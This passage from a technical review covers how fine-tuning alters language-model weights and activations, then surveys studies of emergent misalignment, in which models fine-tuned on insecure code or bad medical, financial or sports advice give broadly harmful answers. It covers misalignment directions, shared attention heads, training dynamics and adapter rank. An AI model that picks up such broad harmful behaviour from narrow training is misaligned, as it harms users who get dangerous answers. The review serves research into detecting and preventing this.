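Different runs tend to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from one 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and training methods. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that either had changed. In the layer they report, this ratio averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the type of matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues compared a DPO run with a PRIME run that used a different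 random seed and different data. PRIME also changed 59% of the weights that DPO changed, compared with 23% expected by chance.

If training on different data changes many of the same weights, their positions probably reveal more about the starting model than about what it learned. Zhu and colleagues explain the overlap in three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts changes its predictions only slightly at each step. If the KL divergence caused by a step is at most K, the length of the step is at most about √(2K/μ), where μ is the lowest sensitivity of the predictions to movement in the directions the step uses.
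2. Pretrained matrices have some strong singular directions, and a small update can't rotate these very far. The sine of the rotation angle is at most ‖ΔW‖/γ, where γ is the gap between the last singular value counted as strong and the next one. Training therefore tends to move along other directions, to which the predictions are less sensitive.
3. Rounding hides the smallest of the resulting changes, so the update looks sparse.

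The two bounds don't establish that training favors weaker directions. The first is loosest when μ is small, as it is in the directions that training is supposed to favor. The second applies to any small update, whether it comes from reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning.

The measurements are more persuasive. Reinforcement learning changed the leading singular directions and values much less than supervised fine-tuning did, even when comparing two versions of Qwen3-14B that performed similarly in mathematics. It also changed "principal weights", the positions with the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of the original matrix, less often than expected by chance. But principal weights also tend to be large, so rounding alone would hide more of their changes.

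A masking experiment avoids some of this difficulty because it intervenes on training. Zhu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model several times, freezing different weights each time and using only the original model to choose them. They tracked how quickly each model's predictions moved away from the original model's. Predictions moved most slowly when they trained only the principal half of the weights, and faster when they trained only the other half. The run that trained all weights that were small or outside the principal half, about 70% of the total, most closely followed the run with no frozen weights and reached similar accuracy.

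This is good evidence that restricting reinforcement learning to the principal weights works poorly. It doesn't show that the masked and ordinary runs learned the same mechanism, since two models can move equally far from the original in different ways.

### Few changed weights don't imply a small mechanism

Changing a few weights can change a matrix's output for every nonzero input. For example, adding the same small number to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix changes only 0.02% of its weights, but the update has full rank. Adding the outer product of two vectors with no zero entries changes every weight, but this update has rank one, so its effect depends only on the input's component along one direction.

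The measured updates have nearly full rank, but a simple mechanism could still have produced them. Rank counts every nonzero singular value, however small. Rounding can turn a simple low-rank change into a sparse change of almost full rank, because it removes some entries and alters others.

Sparsity also depends on the coordinates used to write down the weights. If training changes only the first of two weights, an update of (1, 0), rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the update into (0.71, 0.71), so both weights change. Zhu and colleagues rotated the coordinates inside some attention layers of Qwen3-4B and permuted the attention heads in one of them, adjusting the matrices together so that the model still computed the same function. After training, the changed positions in these layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run only about as much as expected by chance. The changed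 positions in layers they had not modified still overlapped strongly.

Zhu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained weights steers the updates. But moving or mixing the weights would reduce the overlap even if both models learned the same thing, unless the rearrangement was undone before the comparison, and they do not describe doing that. With plain gradient descent and exact arithmetic, rotating the coordinates would rotate the update, and the model would behave the same throughout training. The positions of the changed weights are therefore a poor description of a mechanism.

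Showing that the mechanism is small would require finding a small part of the update that passes the tests of necessity, sufficiency and specificity. The retraining experiment shows that a particular set of weights is sufficient for training. However, 20% of a 7-billion-parameter model is 1.4 billion weights, and the researchers needed a finished run to identify them.

### New directions in adapter-trained models

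Adapters concentrate their changes in a few directions. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) applied singular value decomposition to whole weight matrices before and after fine-tuning, rather than to the difference between them. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity with every singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. The lowest possible similarity between a vector and its best match in a full set of perpendicular directions, ignoring sign, falls from 0.71 in two dimensions to 0.016 in 4,096.

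In RoBERTa models trained on six classification tasks, adapters with ranks up to 16 introduced intruder dimensions among the ten strongest singular vectors of the weight matrices. In LLaMA2-7B models trained on mathematics or code, adapters with ranks up to at least 256 did the same. Full fine-tuning almost never introduced them, and neither did an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics.

Rank matters because it affects how large an update's singular values are. Suppose the squared entries of ΔW add up to 100. If ΔW has rank 1, its only nonzero singular value is 10, which may be larger than many of the original weight matrix's singular values. If the same total is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each singular value is only about 0.16.

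The adapter also changes the update itself. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, one step of plain gradient descent gives

Full fine-tuning: ΔW = −ηG
Adapter: ΔW = −η(α/r)² G A₀ᵀA₀

where A₀ is the random starting value of A. The same example therefore has a different effect on the weights, because the adapter can initially respond only to the input directions in A₀.

Other training choices affect the number of intruder dimensions. Higher learning rates produced more of them. Freezing A and training only B produced far fewer. Setting α to 8 instead of twice the rank led to intruder dimensions at every rank tested, although accuracy on the target tasks was about the same.

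Intruder dimensions develop gradually. Shuttleworth and colleagues followed one matrix through training and found that the singular values of its intruder dimensions grew, so these dimensions ranked higher among the matrix's singular vectors. Their directions also kept changing. The final direction therefore combines influences from different stages of training and doesn't correspond to any particular training example.

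These results can be consistent with those of Zhu and colleagues, who found that supervised fine-tuning rotates the leading singular directions substantially. Zhu and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, while Shuttleworth and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with adapters. The two studies also used different models and measures. A direction can rotate more than it would in reinforcement learning and still be too similar to the original to count as an intruder.

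### Intruder dimensions and forgetting

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that models with more intruder dimensions tend to forget more, as measured by their loss on pretraining text. The rank correlation between the number of intruder dimensions and this loss was 0.97 for RoBERTa models trained with different learning rates and for different lengths of time, and 0.59 for LLaMA2. The number of intruder dimensions did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task. Longer training and higher learning rates could increase both forgetting and the number of intruder dimensions, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

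The researchers therefore weakened the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix after training. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on the new task and in forgetting when they kept 70% or 30% of that dimension's strength.

| Model and training data | Adapter rank | Accuracy, 70% kept | Forgetting, 70% kept | Accuracy, 30% kept | Forgetting, 30% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0% | −33.2% | −1.6% | −50.6% |
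| RoBERTa, sentence comparison | 1 | −0.6% | −11.0% | −8.3% | −14.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7% | −28.2% | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5% | −15.5% | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | +0.3% | −4.3% | −5.0% | −12.7% |

Modestly reducing the strength of intruder dimensions usually reduced forgetting with little effect on accuracy. Larger reductions sometimes considerably harmed performance on the new task, so intruder dimensions carry part of what the model learned. When the researchers weakened original singular directions of similar strength, forgetting increased.

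That control shows that intruder dimensions differ from the pretrained directions, but not that they differ from the rest of the weight difference ΔW. Shrinking almost any part of ΔW moves the model back towards the original and could reduce forgetting. A more informative control would shrink other parts of ΔW by the same amount.

Intruder dimensions can't be the only cause of forgetting, because full fine-tuning produced almost none of them yet generally caused more forgetting than adapter training, even at equal accuracy. But when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging the adapter into the weights after each one, the adapter-trained models accumulated intruder dimensions and lost their earlier abilities faster than the fully fine-tuned model, especially at low ranks.

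### Why activations change most in late layers

Developers who freeze early layers or put adapters only in late ones assume that fine-tuning acts mostly near the output. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) examined this pattern in 240 runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The runs used Wikipedia sentences and did not include instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback.

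Billa measured changes in activations rather than weights. He recorded the activations for 290 texts at seven depths before and after fine-tuning, rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining difference. A line fitted to the seven differences has a positive slope if the change grows towards the output. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs.

Late layers often receive larger gradient updates, which could explain the pattern. To test this, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step, keeping its direction but setting its length to 0.1% of the length of that layer's weights.

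The table compares the slopes for text prediction and for SimCSE, which trains a model to represent each sentence by a distinctive vector.

| Model | Text prediction, ordinary | Text prediction, equal steps | SimCSE, ordinary | SimCSE, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| OPT-125m | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.23 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.85 | −0.01 |
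| Pythia-160m | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.42 | −0.11 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

For text prediction, equal steps removed the slope in Pythia-160m but made it steeper in OPT-125m and GPT-2. The SimCSE results are harder to interpret. In the four models other than BERT, the early layers received almost no gradient during ordinary training, so enlarging their updates mostly amplified noise.

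Billa suggests that the layout of the layers matters. In BERT, OPT and GPT-2, the MLP in each layer receives the output of attention, while in Pythia and CodeGen the two run in parallel. The difference did not persist in larger models. For text prediction with equal steps, the slope was 0.27 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.10 in OPT-1.3B.

A layer's activations also reflect changes in earlier layers, so differences can accumulate towards the output even if every layer's weights change by the same proportion. Even a slope that remains with equal steps therefore doesn't show that late layers learned more, and it is compatible with the even spread of changed weights that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

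The training objective influences the slope. In eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper for objectives whose initial gradients differed more from those of the pretraining objective. Architecture had more influence than the objective on how widely the change spread across layers. The last layer accounted for 98% to 100% of the total measured change in GPT-2 and OPT, but only about half in Pythia and CodeGen.

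Billa tested whether the layers whose activations change most are the best place to learn a task. The experiment compared adapters in those layers, in randomly chosen layers, and in all layers, with the same total number of trainable parameters. Spreading the adapters over all layers gave the lowest final loss, or tied for it, in all six combinations of model and objective. For Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, the layers that had changed most gave a lower loss than random layers on all three objectives. For BERT, they did worse than random layers on two of the three.

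## Emergent misalignment as a test of both kinds of account

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*). Neither kind of account had predicted the result. Researchers have since compared the finished models and followed the training runs, often with the same datasets, so we can check what each approach predicted, what it only described afterwards, and where it was wrong.

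### How researchers measure it

The original dataset has 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contains an undisclosed vulnerability. A matching set contains secure code. Turner and colleagues (2025) later added datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

In the usual test, a model answers each of eight open-ended questions dozens of times. Another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

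The measured rate of misalignment depends on details of the test. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers, or 4.8% of all answers. The choice of questions matters more than whether incoherent answers are counted. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions for the interesting answers they drew. The misalignment rate was 20% on these questions and 6% on 48 preregistered questions.

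Schreiber and Goldstein had models complete 240 sentences. They compared the average score of a model trained on insecure code with that of the same model trained on secure code, to subtract any harm caused by fine-tuning on code in general.

### Directions that separately trained models share

Researchers find a misalignment direction by averaging a fine-tuned model's activations over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned ones. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on different datasets had similar directions, with most cosine similarities above 0.8. They also reduced misalignment in one model by intervening with a direction from another.

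The similarity describes finished models. Using one model's direction on another tests a prediction, because the direction could have failed. It worked on the models Soligo and colleagues tested, but Li and colleagues found that it doesn't work in general. They added insecure code and a dataset in which the assistant states unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote some of the advice and tastes as code without changing the content.

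| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

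The directions are similar when the training examples have a similar format, and changing only the format reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. The clearest evidence against a universal direction comes from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing this model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%.

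Cosine similarity can be misleadingly high when two directions both have a large component along the directions in which activations vary most. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for this by rescaling the activations, which reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The largest remaining similarity between datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice, while repeated runs on insecure code gave directions with similarities of 0.75 to 0.84.

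A model's own direction still has a causal effect. Drake and Eberstadt studied a Qwen2.5-32B model that gave misaligned answers 21% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Removing its direction from a band of layers lowered the rate to 10%, while removing random directions left it near 22%. They also added a direction from one model to a second model that had only pretraining in common with the first. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions of the same length.

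The static account therefore correctly predicted the effects of intervening on each model's own direction. But emergently misaligned models do not all share one direction, at least when they are trained on differently formatted data.

### Do the models also share attention heads?

If similar directions come from similar computations, the same components should produce them. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. They looked at attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. They trained three adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on medical, financial and sports advice, and ranked the heads as follows:

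1. Compute each model's misalignment direction from 50 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers.
2. Take the output of one head in the fine-tuned model and put it in place of that head's output in the original model.
3. Measure how much closer this brings the original model's activation to the misalignment direction at a later layer.
4. Repeat for all 368 heads before that layer and keep the top five.

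Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five had been chosen at random, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001. But that comparison overstates how surprising the overlap is, because Haseeb and Tahir used the same 50 pairs of answers for all three models. The original model's activations already differ somewhat between the two kinds of answer, which would make the three directions similar and help the same heads rank highly.

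The interventions are more informative. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after replacing the outputs of five heads with those of the original model.

| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

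Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model to another, then measured how strongly the second model preferred misaligned answers from a fixed set. On average, the transferred outputs had between 59% and 119% of the effect of the second model's own outputs.

These results support a prediction of the static account, but only for three similar datasets. Haseeb and Tahir trained one model per dataset and used nine prompts for the final tests. Insecure code, where the shared direction broke down, would be a harder case. The heads also don't show where fine-tuning changed the weights, because a head's output depends on every earlier layer.

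### A sudden turn in a rank-1 adapter

Turner and colleagues made a dynamical claim about the same behaviour. They trained a single rank-1 adapter, which can write in only one direction, b, and reported that b rotated abruptly as misbehaviour set in. Their measure compares the movement before and after each step t:

r = cos(bₜ₋₅ − bₜ, bₜ₊₅ − bₜ)

Suppose b moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and then to (3, 0). From the middle point, the earlier and later positions lie in opposite directions, so r is −1. If b's second move is to (2, 1) instead, it turns a right angle and r is 0. If b goes back to (1, 0), r is 1.

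The measure describes a turn in the path of b, which can be much sharper than the change in b's direction. If b is already long, a short sideways movement brings r close to 0 but hardly changes b's direction. Random movement also brings r close to 0, because two random steps in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Researchers therefore leave out steps where b hardly moves.

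A vector can also point in a harmful direction before it is long enough to change the model's answers. To separate direction from length, Turner and colleagues multiplied the adapter by a constant at different checkpoints. They reported that misaligned answers from the enlarged versions increased sharply at about the stage of training when the vector turned. This is good evidence that the new direction could cause misbehaviour, although the enlarged adapters were stronger than any that occurred during training.

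Turner and colleagues described the turn from runs they had already recorded. If the turn is a general sign of emergent misalignment, it should also coincide with the behaviour in new runs.

### Switching between harmful and sound advice

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a sound one. Some runs used risky advice, then sound, then risky again, and others started and ended with sound advice. One set-up used a single rank-1 adapter, and another used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

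In the first risky phase, the rank-1 adapter changed direction sharply around step 200. In later phases it changed direction many times, even while the model was training on sound advice, and the changes became larger. Rao and colleagues found no consistent match between these changes and the share of misaligned answers.

This weakens but doesn't refute the claim that a turn marks the start of misbehaviour. For the first phase, Rao and colleagues compare turns in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from the rank-32 runs, so the comparison can't show whether direction and behaviour changed together within a single run. The later phases are also unusual because they start from an adapter that has already learned something else. A better test would track both measures in the same run and train another new adapter on harmless data as a control.

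Rao and colleagues also found that an apparently rapid and lasting recovery from misalignment was mostly due to a difference in answer length. At first, about 40 examples of sound advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even after risky training resumed, which suggested that the order of training had a lasting effect. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

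The mistake matters for dynamical accounts in general. At each training step, the model learns everything the examples have in common, including their length, so a curve of behaviour over time doesn't show which shared property caused the change. Rao and colleagues do not explain how longer answers produced the apparent recovery.

### Why the broad solution can be easier to learn

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice usually learns to misbehave more broadly, even though it could lower its training loss by giving bad advice only on medical questions. Soligo and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They could produce a narrow version only by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. The broad solution was more efficient, meaning that a weight change of a given size lowered the training loss further,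 and more stable, meaning that the loss rose less when they disturbed the learned weights.

Gradient descent can favor general harmfulness over narrow harmfulness when the general direction reduces the loss more efficiently. Suppose the training loss falls as m increases, where m = 2a + c, a is the distance the weights move along a direction that makes the model harmful in general, and c is the distance they move along a direction that makes it harmful only on medical questions. Gradient descent moves the weights twice as far along the general direction at every step, because that direction has twice the effect on m. When m reaches 5, a is 2 and c is 1, so the general direction has contributed 4 of the 5. Using the narrow direction alone would require c = 5, a weight change more than twice as long.

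In this example, the broad direction only has to be available after pretraining and lower the loss quickly, and no step involves a preference for harm. In the per-step formula, such a direction would make the tangent kernel large between the training examples and unrelated questions. This explains emergent misalignment in terms of learning dynamics, but nobody had measured the kernel and predicted the behaviour beforehand.

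The explanation can be tested. If the broad solution is much easier to reach, different ways of running the same training should usually lead to it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss was also better aligned. A large difference of this kind would suggest that the better-aligned run had found a narrower solution.

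The largest difference was 16 to 17 points out of 100 with 24 test questions, but only about 2 points with 320 questions about harmful subjects, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. Models with lower training loss tended to be less aligned, with a correlation of up to 0.84 between loss and alignment score.

This fits the efficiency explanation, but it is a fairly weak test. A learning-rate schedule changes the size of the steps but not the loss function, and Soligo and colleagues found the narrow solution by changing the loss. Zhang and colleagues also tried the schedules on only one model and one dataset.

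### Stopping before the misbehaviour appears

In the example above, the broad direction accounts for most of the change from the first step onward, so general harmfulness should appear along with the trained skill. Schreiber and Goldstein found a different order for insecure code. They trained rank-32 adapters for 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, using two random seeds for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both seeds, and three others with one.

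The table shows the last checkpoint at which a model trained on insecure code was not significantly worse aligned than its secure-code counterpart.

| Model | Share of the coding task learned | Last safe step, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 93% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 100% | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 75% | 12 |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 97% | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 87% | 28 |
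| Qwen3-30B-Base, second seed | 100% | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 99% | 36 |

In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped training early, kept at least 90% of the new skill and avoided any detectable misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore attribute the misalignment to overtraining. They couldn't save checkpoints for GPT-4o, but training it at 3% of the default learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

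Misalignment appears late relative to the coding task but early in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped being safe soon after step 8, when four fifths of the run remained. "Safe" here means that a test with 720 completions found no significant difference, so a smaller change could already have begun.

Training on bad medical advice gave almost the opposite result. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the skill without being misaligned. The broad change came early, as the efficiency explanation would suggest. But the test sentences also cover harm and human safety, which are closer to bad medical advice than to insecure code, so the early change may partly be the trained behaviour itself.

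The order of events is a finding about training dynamics that nobody could obtain from the final weights. The per-step formula didn't predict it, although Betley and colleagues had already compared emergent misalignment to grokking, in which a model generalizes long after it has fitted its training data. The results for insecure code contradict the simplest version of the efficiency explanation, in which the model always learns the broad solution first.

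Schreiber and Goldstein also report that larger models are more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment after training on insecure code. They found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters. This threshold doesn't apply to all training data, since Haseeb and Tahir's models with 3 billion parameters gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of prompts outside the training subject.

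### Predicting misbehaviour from the original model

A dynamical account should predict which questions will draw harmful answers. A training step mainly affects inputs that resemble the training inputs, so answers should change most for questions whose activations are close to those of the training prompts, provided that the error signals push those answers in a similar direction.

Li and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, choosing only ones that could draw a harmful answer. Using the original model, they measured the distance between each prompt's activation and the average activation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored its answers for harmfulness. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. For the original models'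 answers, it was only −0.07.

This is one of the few successful predictions that use only the original model and the training data. A static account can't provide it, because there is no weight difference before fine-tuning. Still, the correlation looks stronger than it would for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best. Open-ended prompts were also closer to the three advice datasets, though not to insecure code, so part of the effect for the advice datasets may come from how much freedom a prompt gives the model.

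The effects of small changes in wording are harder to predict. When the researchers added random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers could change by more than 50 points, but distance had almost no correlation with the change. A direction they fitted to the scores of other prompts had higher correlations, from 0.53 to 0.75. But fitting it requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so it can't predict the result of a fine-tuning run in advance.

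The same limitation applies to one of Zhang and colleagues' results. They predicted alignment scores from the original model's activations and explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, but they fitted the predictor to the fine-tuned model's scores. Another of their measurements is closer to the per-step formula. They measured how much of each test prompt's original activation lay in the directions most common among the training prompts. In the middle of the model, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similarly the activations for the two sets of prompts moved during fine-tuning. In the last layer it explained only 26%, and random directions explained less than 5% in both places.

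These results are also evidence against a popular explanation, that fine-tuning gives the model a general evil persona. If it did, harmfulness should depend little on the distance from the training data. Li and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with original models instructed to act evil. Across four models, the average correlation between harmfulness and distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code and −0.08 with the evil instruction. However, the instructed models differed greatly from each other, and for Olmo the correlation was about the same either way.

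Activation distance is only a rough substitute for the full kernel because it leaves out how training on each answer changes the model. Examples of insecure and secure code have similar prompts but very different effects. Reddy and colleagues used gradients to trace harmful answers back to training data (see "Following the update through the whole training run"), and the original model's gradients barely separated the two kinds of code. So the original model can show where misbehaviour is likely to appear without showing which training answers will cause it.

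### Low-rank adapters can spread harm that full fine-tuning doesn't

The outcome can depend on the training method as well as on the data and the original model. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the same insecure code in two ways. With rank-32 adapters, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which was about the same rate as after training on secure code. The difference appeared across four random seeds, and changing the learning rate or the number of epochs did not produce misalignment in the fully fine-tuned model.

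The share of misaligned answers also depended on the adapter's rank. In a separate series of runs, it fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Higher ranks also made the model answer ordinary questions with code more often, which could hide misalignment. But the share also fell with rank among answers written in prose, from 15.8% to 3.1%.

Neither account predicted this, although static measurements described it afterwards. Drake and Eberstadt measured the cosine similarity between the average change in activations and the misalignment direction, which fell from 0.17 at rank 1 to 0.05 at rank 64 and reached −0.10 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on secure code moved the activations just as far against the misalignment direction, so the reversal comes from the method rather than the insecure code.

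Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little freedom to build a separate mechanism for insecure code, so it uses a broad direction that pretraining already provided. This extends the efficiency explanation, since restricting the weight change makes an efficient direction more valuable. It also fits the finding that adapters concentrate more of their change in a few strong directions, including the intruder dimensions described in "Why training methods leave different patterns in the weights".

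A lack of capacity may not be the whole explanation. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, a rank-1 adapter was enough for most of the gain from reasoning training, and writing insecure code doesn't seem obviously harder. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low misalignment at every rank, although an adapter of a given rank has fewer trainable parameters in a smaller model. Full fine-tuning with a penalty on the distance from the original weights didn't produce misalignment either. The rate stayed at or below about 1%, even when the penalty was strong enough to prevent the model from learning to write insecure code.

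The effect also depends on the data. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, so full fine-tuning isn't safe in general, and a theory that considers only the rank of the update would predict the wrong result for this dataset.

The most surprising result was that pushing activations away from the misalignment direction during training raised the rate of misalignment in a 7-billion-parameter model from 24% to 50%. Pushing them along random vectors of the same length gave rates of 15.5% to 19.4%. In contrast, removing the misalignment direction from a finished model trained on medical advice had halved its misalignment.

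Compensation during training can explain this. Suppose that fitting the training data requires an activation of 5 along the direction, and the researchers subtract 4 at every step. The weights then have to produce 9, so when the subtraction stops, the activation is 9 instead of 5. In the per-step formula, the subtraction maintains the gap between prediction and target, so training continues to push in the same direction. Chen and colleagues (2025) had used the reverse effect to prevent unwanted traits, by adding a trait's direction during training so that the weights had less to learn.

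The static account is right that the finished model uses this direction, but a prediction based only on removing the direction after training would have been wrong about training itself. Drake and Eberstadt also pushed a model towards the direction while training it on insecure code, and found no more misalignment than when they pushed it in random directions. They conclude that the behaviour can't be reduced to movement along one direction. But compensation could produce the same result, because training is likely to change the weights less when the researchers are already supplying the change.
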